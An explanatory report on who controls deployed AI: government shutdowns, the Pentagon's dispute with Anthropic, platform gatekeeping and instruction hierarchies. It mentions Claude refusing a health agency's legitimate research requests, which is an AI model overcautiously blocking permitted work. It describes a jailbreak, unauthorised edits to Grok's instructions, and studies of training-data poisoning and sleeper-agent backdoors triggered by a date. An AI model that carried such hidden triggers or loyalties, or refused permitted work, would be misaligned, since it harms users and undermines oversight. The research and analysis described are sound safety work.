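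The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine a general-purpose model, ask its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a measure up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore make a developer choose between changing its model and losing European customers. The act doesn't let the Commission claim a model for public use, and it excludes military and national security uses.

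In an emergency, Britain can use regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to requisition or confiscate property, even without compensation, though the regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers require communications companies to maintain the technical ability to hand over data. After Britain reportedly gave Apple such an order, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users in February 2025. A company may be able to respond to an order to redesign its product by withdrawing the feature or leaving the market.

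### How Washington switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, wherever they were.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not mention. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script's requests began to fail at 9:59 that evening, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. If the insurer in Utrecht had built its chatbot on Fable, it would have had to switch to another model that night.

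Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm also explains that limiting the order to foreigners did little to protect anyone else, because many requests reach a model through other companies' software. Checking who logs in to Anthropic's own website would not have shown whose questions the model was answering.

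The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Officials quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said Amazon and five other companies testing Fable had found one that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws.

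Both accounts may be accurate. The officials described what the bypass could reach, and Anthropic described what it had seen the bypass do. A published test on hard, unknown flaws could have settled the matter, but Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Amazon would not discuss its advice to governments. It owns shares in Anthropic and sells its models, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes a purely commercial motive less likely, although Amazon also develops its own models.

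The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded to the government's warnings. A senior official accused the company of recklessness and said it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings. A source close to the company said that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix a problem. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak, but this comes from anonymous sources.

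In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
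- report malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

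Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court considered whether the order was lawful. Anthropic could plausibly have argued that Fable's answer to a foreign customer isn't an export of the model, because the customer never receives the weights. Winning that argument might have taken months, during which Anthropic would have earned nothing from its best model. The government could therefore use a power of uncertain scope to get promises about models that Anthropic had not yet built.

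### Requests that are hard to refuse

Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June setting up voluntary tests of frontier models. Developers could offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. FOX Business, citing several sources, reports that officials had told Anthropic its June release would be the first test case. The government could still impose a mandatory export order on a company that disappointed officials.

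Later that month OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company didn't consider the process "optimal". Fable was still offline at the time. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but seeing what had just happened to a competitor may also have influenced it.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. AP described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and gives the government no new legal powers, though the Commerce Department can still send letters to companies that sign it.

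### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon then told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

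Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would give Americans little protection. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

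The Pentagon argued that Congress and the president set the limits on military action, and that a company that adds its own can overrule officials whom voters can hold to account. It also worried that if a commander's software refused a task in the middle of an operation, people could die while lawyers argued over a contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic had expected officials to telephone for permission if they needed an exception. Anthropic had apparently meant this as a concession, but it would have alarmed military planners.

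On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of five o'clock on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that buying Claude was a security risk and the second that the military needed it.

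Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement was the most dangerous part of the episode for Anthropic, because it would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft cut the company off at once. All three host Anthropic's models and sell cloud services to the American military.

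His formal decision on 3 March was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from military supply chains under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said they were "very close".

### Two statutes, two rulings

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
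| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of appeals in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
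| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the first definition, because nothing suggested that it would sabotage its own product. She also held that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings went beyond what the statute allowed. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a hearing first. She cited the government's continuing interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear Anthropic. But she said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk reports that her ruling set aside final orders from eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

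The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training itself as manipulation, because Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, a reading under which the supplier's motive doesn't matter.

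The majority had two main pieces of evidence that Claude might fail when needed. A public health agency had found that Claude refused some of its researchers' requests, and Anthropic had questioned whether its terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation. Lin had considered both incidents and thought they were weak evidence. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out. That standard is much easier for a government to meet.

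The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after installation, an ability that would affect who directs the model in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates.

The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the statutes, since Steptoe notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They conflict over why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court thought it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Hegseth's announcement supports both accounts, because he demanded unrestricted access and also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

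### The argument over the appeal ruling

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant hostile acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a lawyer at a technology industry association, quotes her warning that any contractor would now count as a risk if it could enforce limits the department considers unreasonable. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of a law whose purpose Congress had explained.

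The majority's reading makes motive irrelevant, which turns almost any enforceable safeguard into a potential supply-chain risk. Congress could have stated that result much more plainly if it had wanted it. The reading does have some support. Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one says "an adversary", and when software refuses a soldier's instruction, good intentions behind the refusal don't make the soldier any safer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief for the government. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that when the institute later opposed a rehearing, it pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI.

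Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards. The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

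Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Losing the Pentagon as a customer hurt the company far less than losing its cloud providers would have.

### Could the government have forced Anthropic to change Claude?

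Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows how far the Act reaches. That probably depends on which of three things he had demanded.

An order to supply the existing Claude on the existing terms, ahead of other customers, would have been an ordinary use of the act. An order to supply it without the two restrictions would have been harder to defend. Commerce Department regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer won't meet its regular terms of sale, though the department can direct otherwise. Anthropic would have argued that its usage policy was a term of sale. The government would have replied that a company cannot use its terms to decide which lawful missions the army carries out.

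An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would have been the hardest of all. The same regulations normally let a supplier decline an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic didn't supply a version of Claude without those refusals. The company could also have argued that forcing engineers to write new behaviour into a model is compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when a judge ordered it to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, which left the question undecided.

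Retraining is also hard to supervise. Willison could use a short script to confirm within about a minute that Fable was off. The Pentagon would have to test a model on the tasks it cared about to confirm that a reluctant developer had removed every unwanted refusal, and some of those tasks arise only in combat. The tests it already runs before using a new Claude model would catch obvious disobedience, but subtler failures might look like the ordinary errors that every model makes.

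A government that can buy elsewhere has little reason to take on these problems. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move from Anthropic to competitors, including OpenAI and Google. Switching would be much less useful if one developer were far ahead of the rest. The government's continued interest in Mythos suggests that it already had some reason to regret the break in cybersecurity.

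Changing suppliers also didn't free the Pentagon from limits on how it uses AI. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits seem similar to the two that Anthropic refused to drop. Amodei had dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI's contracts may well differ from Anthropic's in who interprets the limits and what happens when the two sides disagree.

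## What leverage comes from controlling where AI is used?

The Pentagon could part with Anthropic because it controlled which models ran on its systems and had other suppliers. Most deployers have some of the same freedom to choose between models. Technology platforms use it to decide which model millions of people encounter first. Governments can also replace officials and soldiers with AI, which would give them a very different kind of power.

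### How a platform chooses for its users

Suppose the woman in Utrecht had asked her iPhone about the burst pipe instead of opening her insurer's chatbot. Holding down the side button starts Siri, Apple's assistant, so Apple chooses which model receives her question first. She could install another assistant, but many people keep the one that came with the device.

Apple also decides, through the phone's operating system, what each app may do. An assistant with permission to read her mail could find the policy document, and one with access to her calendar could book a plumber. An assistant that can search years of her messages may also be more useful than a more capable one that has no data about her. A platform can also give all its existing users a new assistant with one update.

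A platform's leverage over an AI developer depends on what users do when the platform removes the developer's product. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot inside a messaging app, and the app's owner bans the chatbot. The developer loses ten users if 90 of them download the chatbot's own app, but 80 if only 20 do. The owner risks little either way, because few people would leave a messaging app that their friends use.

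### Apple picks Google's model for Siri

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, according to their joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple's AI features would continue to run on its own devices and private cloud. Apple has more than two billion active devices, according to Reuters' *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri* (2026). Apple kept ChatGPT, which it had added to Siri in late 2024, as an option for harder questions. By June a rebuilt Siri was available to developers who joined a waiting list, and Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, thought it had come a long way.

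Apple and Google did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, or roughly 50 cents per active device. In web search, by contrast, Google pays Apple tens of billions of dollars a year, according to Reuters, to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Google can earn that back by showing advertisements to people who search. With Siri, Google supplies a component of Apple's product, and Apple keeps the relationship with the user. The low price may reflect Apple's bargaining position, but it may also reflect that Apple runs much of the service on its own machines.

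Apple still needed a supplier. It had delayed the Siri upgrade, and its first generative AI tools had met a lukewarm reception. OpenAI may not have wanted the job. The Decoder's *New Apple-Google deal pushes ChatGPT to the sidelines on iPhone* (2026) relays a claim from someone close to OpenAI that the company had decided against becoming Apple's custom supplier and was building its own devices instead. OpenAI would have reason to make the same claim if it had wanted the contract and lost it.

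The same article reports, again citing an anonymous source, that ChatGPT's place in Siri had brought OpenAI almost no additional traffic. This could mean that being an optional extra is worth far less than being the default, or that few people asked the old Siri anything difficult.

### What the search remedies say about AI

In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that paid for default placement. His remedies in September 2025 also covered generative AI, because he wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance to chatbots. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, though it may still pay phone makers to feature it. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year so that competitors would get regular chances to bid. Google appealed.

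These terms restrict Google's ability to buy placement but leave Apple free to choose among the bidders. They also don't fit the Siri agreement well, because Apple is building Gemini into its own assistant rather than distributing a Google-branded app.

### Meta closes WhatsApp to other assistants

Meta owns WhatsApp, which has more than three billion users, and offers its own assistant, Meta AI. Other companies could also offer assistants there, through the interface that businesses use to talk to customers. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026. The ban applied only where AI was the main service, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*, so the insurer in Utrecht could have kept a claims chatbot on WhatsApp, but OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT.

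| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The European Commission opens an antitrust investigation |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect |
| February | The Commission warns Meta that it may order temporary measures |
| 4 March | Meta readmits competitors for a fee |
| May | Meta offers one month of free access |
| 9 June | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access within five working days |
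| 13 July | ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area |

The June order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position and that the fee amounted in practice to another ban. If Meta disobeys the order, it could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual turnover. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes interim measures that Italy's competition authority imposed in a separate case.

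Meta replied that WhatsApp isn't a key route to AI assistants because people can find them in app stores, on websites and on their devices. It also objected to giving OpenAI and other large companies free use of a product that European businesses pay for. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that access was unnecessary, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

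Meta's first argument is fairly strong as applied to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) says more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, and directs them to its own apps. ChatGPT has since grown to about 1.2 billion weekly users. The two figures measure different things, but WhatsApp's share was probably only a few percent, and many of those people could have followed ChatGPT elsewhere. A start-up whose customers know it only as a contact in WhatsApp could lose nearly all of them. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, names Luzia and Poke among the smaller assistants on WhatsApp in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). She feared the market might tip towards Meta before the investigation was over.

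The Commission acted unusually fast, with a power it had last used in 2019. Even so, ChatGPT was missing from WhatsApp for almost six months, a long time in a fast-moving market. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that OpenAI restored the service only in the countries the order covers.

### Why ChatGPT could grow without a phone

ChatGPT's growth is the best evidence against the idea that platforms decide which model people use. OpenAI owned no phone or operating system, but people found ChatGPT by typing its address or searching for it in an app store. When a product is much better than the one preinstalled on the phone, defaults don't seem to stop people from switching for long.

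ChatGPT grew while Siri and other built-in assistants were weak. If those assistants become about as good as ChatGPT, fewer people will have a reason to look for an alternative. ChatGPT also relied on Apple and Google to list its app, and it grew mainly as a way to ask questions, which requires few permissions. An assistant that books a plumber needs much more help from whoever controls the phone. OpenAI's plan to build its own devices suggests that it takes this dependence seriously.

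Switching phones to get a better assistant is also harder than switching apps. In a poll attached to Bhutani's article, 36 percent of respondents said they would consider changing platforms for better AI features, some only if their privacy was protected, and 28 percent said they were too entrenched to switch. The poll had just 72 voters, all readers of a website about phones, so the figures are only suggestive.

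### Rulers need people who can refuse

A government that deploys AI has a different kind of leverage. Forethought begins by observing that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to carry weapons and officials to collect taxes, and any of these people can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned ten months later.

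AI staff trained to obey one leader would remove this check. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be this obedient by default, because governments and armies would face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. Its researchers worry that leaders will use their legitimate authority to demand loyal systems anyway, and that a war or other emergency would leave little time for scrutiny.

It is also hard to specify when an AI system should refuse. Two authorities may disagree about what the constitution allows. The system may have less information about the situation than a human official would, and a leader could feed it falsehoods. Militaries have so far built AI to follow instructions and left the legal judgement to human operators. A system that could prevent a coup would sometimes have to disobey a commander who insisted that an order was legal, and commanders have good reasons to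 distrust software that disobeys them.

### A tax agency without its staff

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch, with instructions to prioritise presidential directives and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan proceed. Suppose the country's tax agency shrinks from 10,000 employees to 300, and the president then wants to punish opposition donors.

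| Step | Who could once refuse | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the donors | An analyst who asks why the agency needs party records | The system matches two databases |
| Approving the audits | An agency lawyer | The system applies rules written by the president's office |
| Auditing the donors | 200 auditors, who might compare their cases | Copies of one model do the work |
| Freezing bank accounts | Regional managers | One political appointee signs |
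| Hearing complaints | Caseworkers who notice a pattern | Another copy of the model replies |

A donor could still go to court, but only after losing access to the money, and a judge who saw only one case might not recognise that it was part of a campaign.

The scheme is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. If each of the 200 auditors had only a 2 percent chance of exposing it, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would stay silent is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent. If only five people knew, the chance would be 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. This calculation overstates how much protection a large staff gives, because real officials influence each other's decisions and a leader can fill an office with supporters.

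Copies of one model are even less independent of each other. If the model has learned to refuse partisan audits, every copy will probably refuse, so the president is unlikely to find a more compliant one in another office. An automated agency could resist abuse better than a human one, provided someone other than the president decides what the model refuses.

Matching records and drafting letters are ordinary office work, so the tax case doesn't require the superhuman AI of the coup scenarios. Governments also rarely use some of their legal powers in full because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would make it easier to use those powers against selected people.

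### Can suppliers, laws or audits restore refusal?

The president needs a model, and a developer could refuse to supply one unless legal safeguards were in place, much as Anthropic refused to drop its two limits for the Pentagon. But a competitor might accept the contract. The agency could also download an open-weight model, which would be good enough for tax letters even if it trailed the best models. A deployer that can switch models can resist its supplier's demands, including demands that protect the public. An army that wants the strongest model would have fewer alternatives.

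Forethought recommends rules that bar government AI from serving partisan interests, require armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and forbid anyone to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A law could also require that people still handle the steps where refusal matters most. If 40 career officials had to approve the account freezes in the example, the chance that nobody would expose the scheme would fall from about 90 percent to about 45 percent. The requirement would achieve little if each official had only ten seconds per file and could not see the others' cases.

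AI staff might be easier to audit than human staff, since a system can record every instruction it receives. Auditors would need access that the president couldn't revoke and records that the president's office couldn't edit. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks the safeguards would reduce the risk considerably, partly because a leader who sees no clear opportunity for a coup may never consider one.

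### Which deployers can use force?

Tax agencies, police forces, immigration services, courts, prisons and armies have coercive authority of their own. They can seize property or detain people, and soldiers and police officers may lawfully kill in some circumstances. Apple, Meta and the insurer have no such authority. Some companies exercise it on a government's behalf, for example by running a prison, but the government can end the contract.

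People can switch insurers or phone assistants but not tax authorities, so competition does little to restrain a government that deploys AI. Its power over them doesn't depend on having the best model. A public authority could order Meta to readmit the competitors it had shut out, but a government that misuses AI has to be stopped by its own courts, legislature, voters or staff. Automation can weaken the staff's ability to do this without any constitutional change.

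Control over military AI could matter even if an army replaced only some of its soldiers. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. But a leader with only a few obedient automated units would still have to worry about what the human soldiers would do.

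## Who can direct a model already in use?

A president who replaces tax officials with AI gains obedient staff only if the model follows the president's instructions over its developer's. The developer shapes the model mostly before the tax agency receives it, while the agency influences its daily work afterwards. Whose instructions the model follows depends on who controls its training and any further training, the filters around it, its standing instructions, tools and updates, the logs of its use, and its weights.

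### From training to custody of the weights

OpenAI controls the training of the model behind the insurer's chatbot in Utrecht, but it can't write a rule into the weights as a programmer writes a line of code. It trains the model on examples and then tests whether the model learned the behaviour, so even the developer directs a model imprecisely.

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model by training it on extra examples. Anyone who has the model's weights can do it. A customer without the weights depends on the developer, which may offer to fine-tune the model on the customer's examples and can reject any it dislikes.

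Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers. Whoever runs the service can change them quickly because the model stays the same. Anthropic uses such filters for Fable and passes blocked requests to an older model.

The insurer writes the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before each conversation, and chooses which tools the model can use. If the insurer doesn't connect the chatbot to its payment system, the chatbot can't pay a claim, regardless of how OpenAI trained it or what the customer types. Withholding a tool is therefore a more reliable control than an instruction, which the model may fail to follow.

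OpenAI decides when to release a new version and when to retire an old one, so the chatbot may start to answer differently even though the insurer has changed nothing. Both companies may keep logs of the conversations, which can reveal misuse and help a developer decide what to correct in the next round of training.

Custody of the weights matters most in a dispute, because a holder with enough compute can keep running the model after the developer objects. But holding the weights doesn't by itself give them the right to change the model. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the US Defense Department needs its contractors to grant it intellectual property rights before it can modify military AI systems without their help. It would also need engineers who could retrain a model without damaging it.

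The common ways of supplying a model divide these controls differently:

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who can watch its use | Who can replace it | Who can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer, and the operator for its own product | The developer, or an operator that switches supplier | The developer or its host |
| Third-party cloud | The developer | The operator, and the cloud company or developer as far as the contract allows | The operator, from the versions on offer | The cloud company, or the developer by ending the supply |
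| Isolated government installation | The developer, before delivery | The government | The government, from the versions it can obtain | The government |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Anyone with a copy, for that copy | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

In every row, the operator can also use instructions and tools to change what the model does. A government with authority over the companies in the first two rows can make them switch a model off, as Washington did with Fable 5. It would have to find every copy of an open-weight model to do the same.

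### Whose instructions prevail

When two instructions conflict, the model's training largely determines which one it follows. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they train for.

The versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* published since September 2025 rank instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and no message to the model can override them, even one from OpenAI. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that operators and users can change. A web page or document that the model reads while working has no authority of its own. The insurer can therefore limit its chatbot to insurance questions. The woman in Utrecht can ask for shorter answers but can't lift that limit, and neither of them can lift a root rule.

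The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users, but it allows exceptions to that order. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, following reasonable instructions without demanding reasons. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against them. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. An instruction never to mention the right to appeal against a refused claim would test that rule. Claude may also refuse a seriously unethical request from Anthropic itself, although Anthropic trains it not to resist correction or shutdown.

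Both documents give the highest rank to the company that wrote them, and either company can rewrite its own. OpenAI did so several times in 2025. The rules also work only as well as the model has been trained to follow them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on conversations in which low-ranking text contradicted high-ranking text. The model's resistance to revealing its hidden instructions improved by 63 percent, and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30 percent. The training reduced violations but did not eliminate them, though newer models are better at following the ranking.

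Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, so outsiders can't use it to learn how Anthropic trained Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies.

### Grok's instructions change overnight

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025 users found that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

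On 14 May, somebody changed the instructions for Grok's replies on X, again without authorisation, according to xAI. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, require review before employees change them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July Grok praised Hitler in its replies. xAI explained that an update had exposed Grok to obsolete instructions for 16 hours. Some of these instructions encouraged it to offend people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

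If xAI's explanations are right, a few sentences in Grok's standing instructions changed what it told people across a large platform within hours, and xAI could undo the change almost as fast. Retraining the model to behave that way would have taken more time and more people. Rewriting standing instructions is therefore the easiest way to direct a model in use, and at xAI one employee could apparently do it alone.

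These changes were also crude. People noticed the one in May because South African politics appeared in Grok's replies on unrelated topics. An instruction that slightly favoured one candidate, and only in answers about an election, could have lasted much longer. Publishing the instructions helps only if the published text is complete, and outsiders can't easily confirm that it is.

### Behaviour planted in the training data

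Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights the way an operator can read its chatbot's standing instructions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of how easily an outsider could exploit this by slipping documents into the training data. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions.

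Researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a request contained a particular phrase. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and runs with different amounts of ordinary data.

A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

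420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

The same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on about 12 billion tokens. The attack still worked when that share was more than 20 times smaller. Larger training sets would have offered protection if an attacker had needed a fixed percentage of the data.

The result is worrying for anyone who trains on text from the open internet, but it gives an outsider only a little power to direct a model. Gibberish is easy to notice and of limited use to an attacker. The largest model in the experiment was also far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers did not establish that so few documents could plant something more complicated, such as a political bias. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the data the developer selects for training.

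A developer faces none of these obstacles. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against examples of the bad behaviour made them better at recognising the trigger, which made the behaviour harder to find.

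The researchers built in that behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces it. Later work at Anthropic found that fairly simple measurements of these models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. Taking such measurements requires access to the weights, which a customer who only sends requests doesn't have. This matters both for the hidden loyalties that Forethought fears and for what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

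### Could Anthropic reach into Claude Gov?

The Pentagon first defended excluding Anthropic by arguing that the company might interfere with Claude during a military operation. Under Secretary Michael stated on 17 March 2026 that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that a government lawyer at a hearing described the fear that Anthropic would go beyond objecting to what the military did and manipulate the software.

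The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down Claude Gov after handing it to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic also can't see what officials ask. One monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the program can't block anything. The two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

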